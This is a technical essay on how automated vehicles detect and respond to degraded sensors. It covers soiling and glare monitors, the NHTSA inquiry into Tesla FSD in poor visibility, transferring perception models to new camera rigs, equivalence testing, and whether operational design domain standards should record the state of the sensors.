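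Statisticians express this as an effective number of observations. If the errors in n frames all have the same correlation ρ with one another, averaging the frames reduces random error only as much as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent frames would. With ρ = 0.9, a full second of video at 30 frames is worth 1.1 independent frames. Ma and Yan allowed for this in their own statistics by treating each recording, not each frame, as the independent unit. Their 1,435 frames per test came from only 27 recordings.

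Waiting helps more when the scene changes in the meantime. When the car turns a corner, a cloud moves across the image or leaves it, while mud stays in the same tile. An alarm that stays in one place through several turns is much stronger evidence of dirt than 30 alarms in one second. But a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 60 metres while a monitor waits two seconds for confirmation. Waiting also does not work for sudden glare, which comes and goes with the direction of travel.

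### Cleaning, slowing down, handing over and stopping

How certain a monitor needs to be depends on what the vehicle does with the alarm. If p is the chance that the alarm is right, acting on it makes sense when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

where C_false is the cost of responding for no reason and C_miss is the cost of ignoring real degradation. With p at 9 per cent, a response is worthwhile if ignoring real degradation would be more than about ten times as costly as responding needlessly. Rinsing a lens probably meets that condition, but braking hard on a busy motorway may not.

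Cleaning is the mildest response. Uřičář and colleagues wanted few false alarms because each one uses up washer water that somebody must refill. A rinse can also test for dirt, because a patch that disappears afterwards was probably dirt. Rinsing does not help with scratches, fog or low sun.

The vehicle can also lower its confidence in the affected part of the image and keep using the rest. This is straightforward for older algorithms that process each region separately, but neural networks combine information from across the image. Uřičář and colleagues noted in 2019 that nobody had studied how these networks behave when only part of the image is soiled. The later experiments with dirt and drops show large losses, so a network may not give normal results even in the clean regions.

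Slowing down reduces the distance at which the vehicle must detect an obstacle. With a delay of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car at speed v needs

v · 1 + v² / 12

metres to stop. At 30 metres a second, that is 105 metres. If glare cuts the range of reliable detection to 50 metres, the car must slow to about 19 metres a second, or 69 kilometres an hour, to be able to stop in time. The calculation requires an estimate of the remaining range, which a simple "soiled" or "clean" label doesn't provide.

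Slowing down for no reason is also risky because it can surprise the driver behind, though the risk may be smaller than it seems. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). However, the Reuters report does not link that braking to degradation alarms.

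Handing control to the driver works only if the warning comes early enough. The driver has to notice it, look at the road, understand the problem and act, and a car at 108 km/h travels 30 metres for every second this takes. A vehicle without a driver must stop by itself. If mud covers one side camera, the other sensors may be able to guide it to the roadside. If low sun blinds every forward camera, a car without lidar or radar may have to either drive on with little information or stop in a lane of traffic.

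### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The best-documented public case in which a vehicle may have failed to detect that its sensors had degraded involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, accelerates and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. FSD relies on cameras alone to perceive the road. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) records that the agency opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. Four Teslas had crashed with FSD engaged after entering areas of sun glare, fog or airborne dust, and one of the crashes had killed a pedestrian.

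NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. By then the case covered 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The agency was also examining six more recent incidents that might be related.

Tesla introduced a degradation detection system when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA also learned of more crashes in similar conditions from Tesla's answers, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

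Tesla began developing an updated detector on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, and the agency's concerns covered both the updated detector and the original.

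NHTSA believes the nine crashes could be an undercount, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. The count also doesn't give a crash rate. NHTSA has since asked Tesla for the monthly distance its cars travel in each driving mode, but a rate for poor visibility would also require the distance driven in those conditions.

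Perhaps only some of these crashes involved a sensor-side shift. Fog and dust scatter light in the scene, before it reaches the car. Glare depends on both the scene and the optics, because the sun supplies the light, while the lens, the windscreen and any dirt on them determine how much of it spreads across the image. The agency's summaries do not divide the nine crashes by cause, so we cannot tell how many a cleaner or better lens might have prevented. A degradation monitor needs to detect all of these conditions, because each one obscures the detector's view.

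Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in an April 2025 earnings call and, by NHTSA's account, said it eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its camera system. Tesla gave the agency a presentation on the technology that July. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), the company asked to keep the marked contents secret because they reveal how its cameras and software process data in low visibility.

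The name suggests that the network uses nearly raw image readings, with little or no processing for human viewers. That could help where an ISP would have discarded faint differences in a bright part of the image. But the raw readings also contain the stray light and its noise, and a saturated pixel stays saturated. Using raw readings could plausibly reduce the harm from glare, but a change in processing alone would not eliminate it. It also would not restore light that fog or dust had scattered away.

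NHTSA's letter of 2 July 2026 contains 24 numbered requests. The agency asked how direct photon counting works, which cars and software versions use it, what tests Tesla has run, and whether the technique would have improved detection in each crash. The agency also asked how long the monitor takes to recognise poor visibility, how much later it alerts the driver, and how often its two versions raise false alarms or miss real degradation.

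Several of NHTSA's requests to Tesla concern the trade-off between misses and false alarms. NHTSA asked what Tesla had changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking and slowing related to poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real cases. It also asked why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also be slower to notice a real warning.

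In its first questions to Tesla, NHTSA wrote that drivers may not know they are responsible for selecting the operational design domain, which means judging whether conditions suit the system. A driver can see fog but may not know how badly low sun affects a camera behind the windscreen.

Tesla's answers to NHTSA were due on 12 August 2026. On 6 August, the agency extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, the individual crashes and false braking (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The investigation was still open then, and neither Tesla's answers nor a final decision seems to be public.

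## What carries over when a manufacturer changes the sensors?

Dirt, glare and drift affect a vehicle without warning, but a manufacturer plans a new camera or lidar long in advance and can retrain and retest the perception system before selling it. Starting over with each new set of sensors would be slow and expensive, so manufacturers want to reuse the labelled recordings, test results and driving record from the old ones.

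### What developers have disclosed

Waymo is replacing the fifth generation of its robotaxi sensors with a sixth. Electrek reports that the new set has 13 cameras instead of 29, four lidars instead of five, and six radars. When Waymo (2024) presented the new sensors, they had covered thousands of miles on the road and millions in simulation. The company wrote that experience from older hardware "drastically reduces the miles needed to train and validate" its models, and it expected to remove the human driver in about half the time. A year and a half later, Waymo (2026) announced the start of driverless operation and described the new system as the product of nearly 200 million driverless miles, which must have been driven with earlier sensors.

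Neither announcement gives the amount of new data Waymo labelled, the share of old recordings it reused, or the accuracy of the two generations on the same scenes. Waymo tested the new rig on closed courses, in simulation and on public roads. When it moved the sixth-generation system to a second vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, it again started with a specialist on board, so it evidently did not consider the earlier tests sufficient.

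Some tests done with the old sensors should remain useful. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data and passes a list of objects to later stages. A simulation that starts from such a list, such as one that checks whether the car yields to a cyclist, does not use the old cameras. Its result still applies if the new sensors produce lists with similar errors, but engineers have to repeat any test of the encoder. The later stages are not fully isolated from the sensors, because the encoder also passes them embeddings, which a new camera can shift even when the list of objects stays the same.

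A driving record reflects the sensors and software together, so its faults and successes are both weaker evidence once either changes. In June 2024, Waymo recalled 672 vehicles that could fail to avoid poles, and Automotive Dive notes that the recall concerned the fifth-generation system with software that Waymo had since updated.

Tesla runs versions of Full Self-Driving on two generations of cameras, with 1.2 and 5 megapixels, according to the Chinese car-news site 新浪汽车's *HW3老车主体验满血FSD有戏了！民间大神手动把特斯拉HW3硬件升到HW4* (2026). Cars with the older computer, HW3, receive a reduced version. *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) reports that Elon Musk has attributed this limit to the computer, which has an eighth of its successor's memory bandwidth, and that HW3 cars will not drive unsupervised. His explanation does not establish how much the older cameras reduce accuracy. Tesla does not appear to have published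 detection scores for each camera generation or described how it retests a software version on both.

The strongest claim comes from the truck developer Waabi (2026), which moved its driving model from a Peterbilt truck to a Volvo with different sensors, without new data or further training. It reports that the Volvo has driven on highways and city streets without human intervention from the first mile. Waabi gives neither the distance nor any perception scores. The distance matters because N miles without an intervention show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the intervention rate is below about 3/N per mile. After 1,000 such miles, the true rate could still be as high as about one intervention every 330 miles.

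Wayve, a British developer, reports that performance on a new vehicle platform improved eightfold after training on 100 hours of data from that vehicle, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. This suggests that a modest amount of data can help considerably, but also that the model did much worse on the new vehicle before the extra training. The eightfold figure alone does not show whether the model ended up performing as well as it had on the old vehicle.

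### Training one model on several rigs

A model trained on images from several rigs needs information about the camera that took each image, because a car that looks small could be far from a wide-angle camera or even farther from one with a longer focal length. *CoIn3D* (Kuang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) supplies this information as maps that hold calibration values for every position in the image.

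The first map contains 1/f², where f is the focal length in pixels. Doubling the focal length makes an object cover four times as many pixels, and the network multiplies its image features by this map to compensate. The second map gives the distance to the ground at each pixel, assuming a flat road. This distance is calculated from the camera's height, angle and focal length, so the network no longer has to learn one camera's height. A third map records how quickly the ground distance changes from one row to the next.

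The last map describes the ray of light that reaches each pixel, using six numbers:

d = R K⁻¹ p,  m = t × d

Here p is the pixel's position, K contains the camera's intrinsic calibration, and R and t are the camera's rotation and position on the vehicle. The vector d is the direction of the pixel's ray, and m, the cross product of t and d, determines where the ray lies relative to the vehicle. A small network layer converts the ground and ray maps into features and adds them to the image features.

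Calibration maps are of limited use if every training image comes from one rig, because the maps then barely vary. So Kuang and colleagues also rebuilt the recorded scenes in 3D and rendered them from cameras with random positions, angles and focal lengths. They trained the detector BEVDepth on nuScenes and tested it on Waymo's public dataset, counting only vehicles. Without their method, it scored an mAP of 4.0, although it already received calibration figures in a simpler form. Adding only the maps raised the score to 21.5. Training with rendered views but no calibration input gave 4.1, probably because the network could not tell which camera each view came from. The maps and rendered views together reached 38.1, compared with 55.2 for a detector trained on Waymo data.

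Different cities and labels account for some of the remaining gap. To isolate the effect of the cameras, the group rendered nuScenes scenes as a Waymo rig would see them. On these images, a detector trained for the original nuScenes rig scored 12.6, and one trained for the Waymo rig scored 43.6. The new method reached 40.1 without training on that exact rig, recovering almost nine tenths of the difference between those scores. However, its training used random camera heights from 1.5 to 2.2 metres, a range that includes Waymo's 2.1. The training and test images also came from the same rendering process, so the result does not cover differences in real optics.

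The next table compares the mAP for cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers after training on one rig and after training on three. Lyft is another public driving dataset.

| Tested on | Trained on that dataset alone | Trained on all three | All three, with calibration maps and rendered views |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 25.5 | 26.7 | 35.8 |
| Lyft | 29.0 | 31.2 | 45.5 |
| Waymo | 29.8 | 30.6 | 38.1 |

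Pooling the recordings added at most 2.2 points, even though it gave the detector much more data. The full method added 8 to 17 points over training on one dataset. Not all of that gain comes from combining rigs, because the method also raised the vehicle score of a detector trained and tested on nuScenes alone, from 47.5 to 52.9. For a detector trained and tested on Waymo alone, it lowered the score from 55.2 to 53.8.

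Another approach is to make images from different cameras look alike before training. *ReDrive* (2026) uses calibration to resample wide-angle videos so that they roughly match the front camera of a second dataset. Resampling can correct differences in focal length, lens distortion and camera angle, but it cannot fully correct a different camera position, because moving a camera shifts nearby objects more than distant ones and reveals surfaces that the original camera never recorded. On the transfer from nuScenes to Waymo, Kuang and colleagues report scores of 11.6 and 14.4 for two methods that warp images, far below the score of their own method.

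### Adapting with few labels or none

A manufacturer that needs high accuracy on one new rig can train its existing model further on recordings from that rig. The table compares average precision on bus data with and without additional labels, using the full results of Tanaka and colleagues for the Japanese robotaxi and bus.

| Training | All classes | Buses | Bicycles | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
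| Taxi data only | 53.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 | 65.0 |
| Then bus data with automatic labels | 52.0 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 58.6 |
| Then 10% of labelled bus data | 61.8 | 70.9 | 53.2 | 64.5 |
| Then all labelled bus data | 64.6 | 82.1 | 55.8 | 64.6 |
| Taxi and bus data together, then bus data | 65.6 | 89.5 | 54.0 | 62.6 |

The first tenth of the bus labels added 8.7 points, and the other nine tenths added only 2.8. The whole bus dataset has about 13,000 frames, so the first tenth covered at most about 1,300. The best overall result came from training on data from both vehicles and then adjusting only the middle layers on bus data. Those layers process the spatial pattern of the lidar points, which had changed, while the labelling rules and the kinds of objects had stayed the same.

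Automatic labels from a larger detector made the model slightly worse overall. They helped with buses but lowered the pedestrian score by more than six points, probably because the larger detector made many errors on small objects. Adaptation without labels is more promising when engineers know exactly how the sensor differs, as when they resample lidar beams to match a new device.

Developers can also use the known differences between old and new cameras to re-render training images. The chipmaker NVIDIA offers software that rebuilds recorded drives in 3D, renders them from a new car's camera positions and reuses the old object labels. In an internal project, training on such images improved precision and recall over an unadapted model before recordings from the new car were available. NVIDIA warns that its software for cleaning up the rendered images cannot correct wrong calibration, recover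 parts of the scene that were never reconstructed, or replace tests with the new cameras. The benefit also depends on the detector. In CamShift, re-rendered training data helped StreamPETR greatly but hardly helped BEVDet.

Calibration files can give an early indication of which planned rigs will reduce detection performance the most. Bader and colleagues calculate a distance between two rigs by pairing each camera on one with its closest counterpart on the other, summing the weighted differences in position, angle and field of view, and adding a penalty for extra or missing cameras. For three of four detectors, this distance ranked the losses on new rigs fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 (1 is a perfect ranking). For the fourth, Fast-BEV, the correlation was only 0.10. A manufacturer could use the distance to decide where to collect data first, but it ignores lenses and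 image processing and does not reliably predict the size of a loss.

### Replaying the same scenes through both rigs

After adaptation, the manufacturer has to show that the new rig is good enough to replace the old one. Finding no significant difference is weak evidence, because a small test often misses a real one. An equivalence test instead starts from the assumption that the new rig is worse by a stated margin, and the rig passes only if the results make that assumption implausible. (Statisticians call the version that rules out only a fall, and not an improvement, a non-inferiority test.)

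A comparison of two sensor rigs is most precise when both record the same scenes. Engineers can mount both rigs on one vehicle, as Bosch did with its lidars, run each rig's own model and compare the results object by object. But two cameras cannot occupy the same place, and a different vehicle's bodywork also changes the view. In 2025, Embacher and colleagues knew of no dataset with simultaneous recordings from two types of vehicle, so they simulated one.

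Rendering old drives from the new camera positions avoids this problem. Wayve's GAIA-3, a model that generates driving videos, can do this to compare vehicle rigs, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. However, the rendered images are based on what the old cameras recorded, so engineers can use them to test the new geometry but not the new lens's flare or the new chip's noise at night.

A fair test must also score both rigs against the same list of objects, covering everything that matters for driving. Bader and colleagues' simulated dataset has 179,926 labelled objects for a ten-camera rig and 159,907 for a six-camera version, because the labels depend on what the cameras can see. If each rig were scored against its own list, the six-camera rig would not be penalised for the roughly 20,000 objects missing from its view.

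### How many objects the test needs

Suppose the old rig has a recall of 95 per cent and the manufacturer wants to rule out a fall of one percentage point. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of approving a rig that is a full point worse, which corresponds to a value of 1.645 on the standard normal distribution. It also wants an equally good rig to pass 80 per cent of the time, which corresponds to 0.842. If the rigs record separate drives, each needs

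n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 5,900 objects.

In paired recordings, objects that both rigs find or both miss contribute nothing to the difference in recall. What matters is the share q of objects that only one rig finds. If q is 2 per cent, the test needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 0.02 / 0.01² ≈ 1,240 objects.

The rigs would then disagree on about 25 objects. The new rig passes if the old rig alone found no more than 14 of them. Engineers should check the assumed 2 per cent in a small trial, because the number of objects required grows in proportion to it. At 5 per cent, the test needs about 3,100 objects.

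Both calculations assume that objects are independent. Repeated frames of one parked van are not, and low sun can hide every car in a street at once. If each scene contributes 20 objects and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 · 0.1, or 2.9, from 1,240 to about 3,600.

An average can also hide a loss on distant pedestrians. If they make up 5 per cent of the objects and their recall falls from 80 to 65 per cent, a gain of 0.8 points on all other objects leaves the overall recall unchanged. A milder form of this occurred with real sensors on the Japanese bus, where the training that gave the best overall score, 12.5 points above the taxi-trained detector, lowered the pedestrian score by 2.4 points.

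The manufacturer therefore needs a separate test for each important group, with its own margin. If the rigs disagree on 8 per cent of distant pedestrians, the test needs about 200 such pedestrians to rule out a five-point fall and about 4,900 to rule out a one-point fall. Requiring a pass in every group also makes it harder for a good rig to succeed. With ten independent tests at 80 per cent power, an equally good rig would pass them all about one time in ten. Raising the power of each test to 98 per cent would increase that to about eight in ten, but require 2.2 times as many objects in every group.

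## Why do operating-domain descriptions rarely record the state of the sensors, and should they?

Retesting can catch a sensor change that the manufacturer plans. But a muddy lens, a new windscreen or a firmware update comes after the vehicle has entered service, and it normally doesn't change the description of the vehicle's ODD.

### What the ODD standard covers

ISO 34503, the 2023 standard for describing ODDs, sorts operating conditions into three classes. Scenery elements, such as lanes, junctions, signs and road surfaces, stay in one place. Environmental conditions include weather, particles in the air, light and data connections. Dynamic elements move, and include other road users and the "subject vehicle", the automated vehicle itself. Scenery takes up eight pages of the standard, the environment four, and the subject vehicle no more than about one.

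The taxonomy (the ordered list of attributes) therefore includes the vehicle, but classes it with the other movable elements. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), the draft circulated for comment a year earlier, gives speed as its example of a limit on the vehicle. A system might drive at up to 70 kilometres an hour in dry weather but only 40 in rain. The cleanliness of a lens cover does not fit easily into this class.

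The standard also has a two-page annex on "vehicle internal aspects", which it calls operational design conditions. A note in the main text points to it for factors that constrain the system "apart from the ODD". The annex is informative, meaning that developers can comply with the standard without following it. The committee therefore knew that a vehicle's own state can limit where it should drive, but placed the subject outside the ODD.

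A developer who wants to record the state of a lens can use the annex or extend the taxonomy. The draft allows new attributes if the developer justifies them, puts them in the right group and provides an objective way to measure them. However, the standard's three main classes do not prompt developers to consider sensors.

*Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) groups the British specification PAS 1883 with the ISO standard because both list attributes of a vehicle's surroundings. OpenODD, which the industry association ASAM was still developing in 2024, is instead a language for writing ODD descriptions that computers can process. It determines how developers write a limit, so a description written in it would still omit the sensors if nobody wrote a limit for them.

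### An attribute that nobody mentions

If a description leaves out an attribute, readers need a rule for interpreting the gap. Shakeri, a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, gives one in mathematical form. Each attribute, such as the type of road, has a set D of possible values. The operational domain contains every combination of those values:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

An ODD specification is a list of statements about attributes, and the ODD is the part of the operational domain where all of them are true. In Shakeri's example, the statements are that the road is a motorway, there are no pedestrians, and the speed is below 60 kilometres an hour. Under the permissive assumption, an attribute that the specification does not mention can take any value. The example does not mention rain, so the system may drive in any amount of rain.

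The ISO draft has a similar rule for levels of detail. A developer who lists "rainfall" without further limits must ensure that the system can handle every kind of rainfall in the taxonomy. If the system can handle only light rain, the developer must state the limit of 2.5 millimetres an hour.

A fourth attribute in Shakeri's example could be c, the share of the front camera's view that mud covers. The specification does not mention c, so a car on an empty motorway at 50 kilometres an hour is inside its ODD whether the lens is clean or c is 90 per cent. Strictly, the lens is not part of Shakeri's operational domain, which covers only "the physical surroundings", but the car still stays inside its ODD because a dirty lens makes no statement in the specification false. Yet Shakeri also writes that the quality of its sensors is one of the main limits on what a vehicle can do.

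Mud on a sensor can also make the other statements in the description appear true when they are false. Shakeri defines ODD monitoring as comparing the specification with the current conditions as the vehicle's sensors measure them. In the rain test by Sabry and colleagues, a monitor that relied on the wet camera and old detector would have confirmed "no pedestrians" in almost 92 per cent of the frames, although a pedestrian was there.

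Sets make the underlying problem clearer. Let safe(θ) be all the scenes that the vehicle can handle when its sensors are in state θ. During development the sensors are in some tested state θ₀, and the developer chooses the ODD so that

ODD ⊆ safe(θ₀)

which means that the vehicle can handle every scene in its ODD. As the sensors degrade, safe(θ) usually shrinks while the written ODD stays the same. The danger lies in the scenes that are still in the ODD but no longer in safe(θ).

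If we extend the permissive assumption to sensors, the developer is promising that the ODD lies within safe(θ) for every possible θ. No camera-only car can keep that promise, since one possible state is that all its lenses are completely covered. The opposite rule, which forbids everything unmentioned, also fails because a lens is always in some state, so a specification that did not mention lenses would forbid all driving. The only workable default is that the ODD applies while the sensors are in a condition the developer has tested. Engineers probably assume this already, but it means little until someone writes that condition down.

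### Four explanations for the gap

The best-supported explanation is that ODD descriptions have to serve people who know nothing about a vehicle's sensors. ISO lists insurers, regulators and local governments among the possible users of its standard, and gives the example of a city council that writes an ODD into the specification for a driverless transport service. The standard also defines a target operational domain, which is the real conditions in a place where various automated systems will have to operate. Those conditions can be compared with a vehicle's ODD only if both are described with the same attributes. Rain and roundabouts can be recorded in both descriptions, but a lens attribute would apply only to the vehicle.

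The draft adds that drivers and dispatchers must be able to understand the ODD. This is a good reason to leave out black levels and tone curves, but not dirt, because "the front camera must be clean" is easier to understand than a limit in millimetres of rain per hour.

Operating-domain descriptions may also omit sensor faults because other safety processes cover them. French law makes this division explicit. According to the French transport ministry's *ODD description elements* (DGITM, 2022), an automated system must ask the driver to take over when its "operating state" no longer allows it to control the vehicle, or when its conditions of use no longer apply. The car industry also has separate standards, with ISO 26262 covering electrical and electronic malfunctions and ISO 21448 covering hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a sensor performs poorly in low sun.

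The division works for a camera that stops sending images. Many sensor-side shifts are harder to assign, as the following table shows.

| Change | Does it break a limit on roads, weather or traffic? | Has a part failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on a side camera | No | Arguably |
| Low sun on a scratched windscreen | Only if the ODD limits the sun's position | No |
| New image-processing settings | No | No |
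| Camera turned by half a degree | No | Yes, but possibly without any sign of it |
| Lidar with more beams | No | No |

The new settings and the denser lidar are difficult cases because every part works as its maker intended. ISO 21448 could cover them in principle, but an engineer would first have to suspect that an apparent improvement, such as a lidar with more beams, can do harm.

Public datasets may have contributed by keeping the problem out of researchers' view. A detector trained and tested on nuScenes, for instance, never receives data from an unfamiliar sensor rig. This helps explain why measurements of sensor-side shifts are scarce. It doesn't explain well why the standards rarely cover sensor state, because carmakers sell many models with different cameras and could have noticed the problem without a public dataset.

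Confidentiality is an obstacle to publishing sensor details, as Tesla's request for secrecy about its camera processing showed. It can explain why a public description is short, but not why a detailed private one is missing, because a manufacturer can still record secret settings in a document that only it and the regulator see. ISO expressly allows different parties to write ODD definitions at different levels of detail.

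### What the new UN rules require

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). It adopted two parallel texts because countries belong to two different agreements.

UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Individual countries can also decline to apply it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement and has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start its own process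 for adopting all or part of such a regulation, and must give its reasons in writing if it cannot. China told the UN working group in January 2026 that it was preparing national rules based on the draft, with more detailed provisions.

Both texts regulate the manufacturer's process more than the vehicle's measured performance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), from a website that summarises UN documents on vehicle rules, lists the main duties in the global regulation. Manufacturers must run a safety management system, test in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor vehicles after sale. They must also write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system can drive safely. UN News (2026) adds that auditors check the management system, which must cover the driving system's whole life. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that a chair of the drafting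 group told WP.29 in March that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict tests with pass marks.

The rules define the ODD as "the conditions under which an Automated Driving System feature is designed to operate" (GlobalAutoRegs). That wording does not restrict the ODD to conditions outside the vehicle, but the usual reading is narrower. AAMVA, the association of American motor vehicle administrators, understood the draft to require limits on places, road types, weather, lighting and traffic density, along with the scenarios the system can handle. It did not mention sensor condition.

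The safety case could also account for sensor state, because it covers dependencies between ODD attributes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes a proposal to clarify that these dependencies also hold between particular values of the attributes. A manufacturer could use such a dependency to link the maximum speed to the state of a lens.

One clause of the regulation mentions "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal for the accompanying guidance document, which treats the three words as one broad category covering any failure in the system's ability to drive within its ODD. This includes warnings from other vehicle systems, faults inside the driving system, and faults without a warning that a human driver would notice.

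That definition depends on a problem's effect, whatever its cause, so even a correctly installed firmware update could count as a fault if it left the vehicle unable to recognise pedestrians. But someone still has to notice the loss, and a driver who would see mud on the windscreen may never see it on a camera.

Another proposal covers the failures manufacturers have to report once vehicles are in use. Its earlier wording mentioned the failure of an actuator, a part that moves the steering or brakes. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that this wording was changed to any hardware failure that compromises the ability to drive, which would include a camera or lidar failure. The text also covers a loss of redundancy or reduced capability. China submitted a separate proposal on sensor failures in February 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*).

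This guidance is non-binding and explains the rules "without introducing new obligations" (GlobalAutoRegs). The examples in one proposal are explicitly neither exhaustive nor compulsory (GlobalAutoRegs). A version dated 13 November 2026 went to WP.29 for its session later that month (GlobalAutoRegs), and the drafters hope it will be adopted in March 2027.

How to handle hardware changes is still partly undecided. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the next phase of work includes "system updates and thresholds" and the description of the ODD, with proposals due by January 2029. The Netherlands has suggested that manufacturers manage changes to AI models through an audited internal process, without a new approval for each update. That would be quick, but it would catch a harmful change in image processing only if the process included a detection test.

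A British paper raises the possibility of approving a driving system as a separate unit, so that a supplier would not have to repeat the whole assessment for every type of vehicle. Some validation would still take place in the vehicle itself. The large performance losses in CamShift, where only the camera positions changed, support keeping that step.

### Where the sensor state could go

The most direct remedy is to add sensor condition to the ODD. The main argument for this comes from Shakeri: a vehicle's ODD changes with every change in its sensor setup, so a description that omits the sensors leaves out something that determines the ODD's boundary. The ODD is also the document that regulators, operators and drivers are most likely to consult. ISO's example of a lower speed limit in rain could easily be extended to driving with a dirty camera.

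However, if the ODD included the state of the sensors, one could no longer compare it with a place. It would also grow quickly. Three states (clean, partly covered and covered) for each of the six nuScenes cameras make 3⁶, or 729, combinations, and the developer would have to justify a limit for each one or justify treating the cameras separately. The extra attributes would also be useless unless the vehicle could measure them. Published soiling monitors raise enough false alarms that a strict limit on dirt would often put a clean vehicle outside its ODD.

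Engineers can avoid most of this by keeping the ODD as it is and treating degradation as a fault that temporarily reduces it. Shakeri mentions this option and credits it to earlier work by Colwell and colleagues. If R(θ) is the set of scenes that the developer permits with sensors in state θ, the vehicle may drive in

ODD ∩ R(θ)

that is, in scenes that belong to both sets. A blocked side camera might rule out lane changes to that side, and glare that shortens the range of reliable detection would lower the maximum speed. The ISO draft already provides for a degraded mode when a vehicle is about to leave its ODD, so the software would need a new trigger more than a new response.

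However, this remedy works only for degradation that the vehicle's monitors detect. A camera that has turned by half a degree triggers no response if the monitors miss the drift, and neither do new image-processing settings, because they are not a fault. Each false alarm also shrinks the operating domain unnecessarily.

An input specification addresses the changes that are not faults. It describes the data that a particular network may receive, including resolution, bit depth and tone curve, rather than roads and weather. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 publication on AI safety in road vehicles, works with an AI system's input space in this sense. For aircraft, Kaakai and co-authors similarly propose defining a learned component's domain by its data rather than by scenarios. Software can check many such limits exactly. For example, a one-line check of bit depth would catch the change from 8 to 10 bits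 that greatly degraded perception in simulations by Liu, Lian and colleagues.

Data can satisfy every limit in an input specification and still be unlike the training data. Suppose a specification gives a range for each of n settings, and the combinations that occurred in training fill the largest ball that fits inside those ranges. The ball takes up 52 per cent of the permitted space with three settings but only 0.25 per cent with ten, so nearly all the permitted combinations were absent from training. Real settings are not spread out so neatly, but the problem does grow with the number of settings. Separate limits work best for settings that should not change at all.

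All three remedies depend on engineers knowing which changes to look for, and sensor-based hazard lists are meant to help with that. CV-HAZOP, which Zendel and colleagues published in 2015, borrows a method from the chemical industry. Analysts combine each property of the light sources, the air, the objects, the camera and the algorithm with guide words such as "less" or "more". For example, combining "less" with the transparency of a lens leads them to consider haze, scratches and dirt. PerCollECT, a collaborative project that began at the Technical University of Darmstadt, uses tree diagrams to connect causes with their effects inside a sensor. The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association derives perception problems from the physical principles of cameras, radars and lidars.

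Unlike datasets, such lists can reveal a hazard before anyone has recorded it, but their usefulness depends on the analysts' judgement. For example, an analyst who applies "more" to the number of bits or lidar beams could easily mark the resulting entry as harmless. A list also does not specify where a vehicle may drive. It is better suited to choosing the contents of an input specification than to replacing one.

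The most sensible arrangement is probably to leave the ODD in the language of roads and weather and add one condition to it, namely that the sensors match a separate record. In Shakeri's notation, the new specification is

Spec′ = Spec ∧ (sensor record satisfied)

where ∧ means "and". A dirty lens then makes a statement false, which the original specification did not allow for. The public needs to read only the one extra condition, while the manufacturer and the approval authority keep the details.

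### A sample record for one camera

The following record is for a camera like the front camera in nuScenes. The image format matches the real camera's, and the focal length follows from its field of view. The other values are illustrative.

| Item | State during testing | Permitted range | Response outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image format | 1600 × 900 pixels, 8 bits per colour, 12 images a second | Exact match | Automated driving stays off |
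| ISP software and settings | Version 1 | Version 1, or a later one that passed the detection test | Return to the last permitted version |
| Tone-curve exponent | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.55 | Repeat the detection test |
| Focal length | 1,140 pixels | Within 1 per cent | Recalibrate |
| Vertical angle | Stored calibration | Within 0.25° | Rely less on this camera's distances and request a workshop visit |
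| Dirt near the horizon | None | Less than 5 per cent of the strip covered | Rinse, then slow down if the dirt remains |
| Windscreen | Part number and calibration date | Calibration newer than the glass | Automated driving stays off until calibration |

Software can check the first two rows easily and reliably by comparing the format and version at every start. These checks would catch a supplier's new chip or an update that someone installed without a detection test. The windscreen row needs only a workshop entry.

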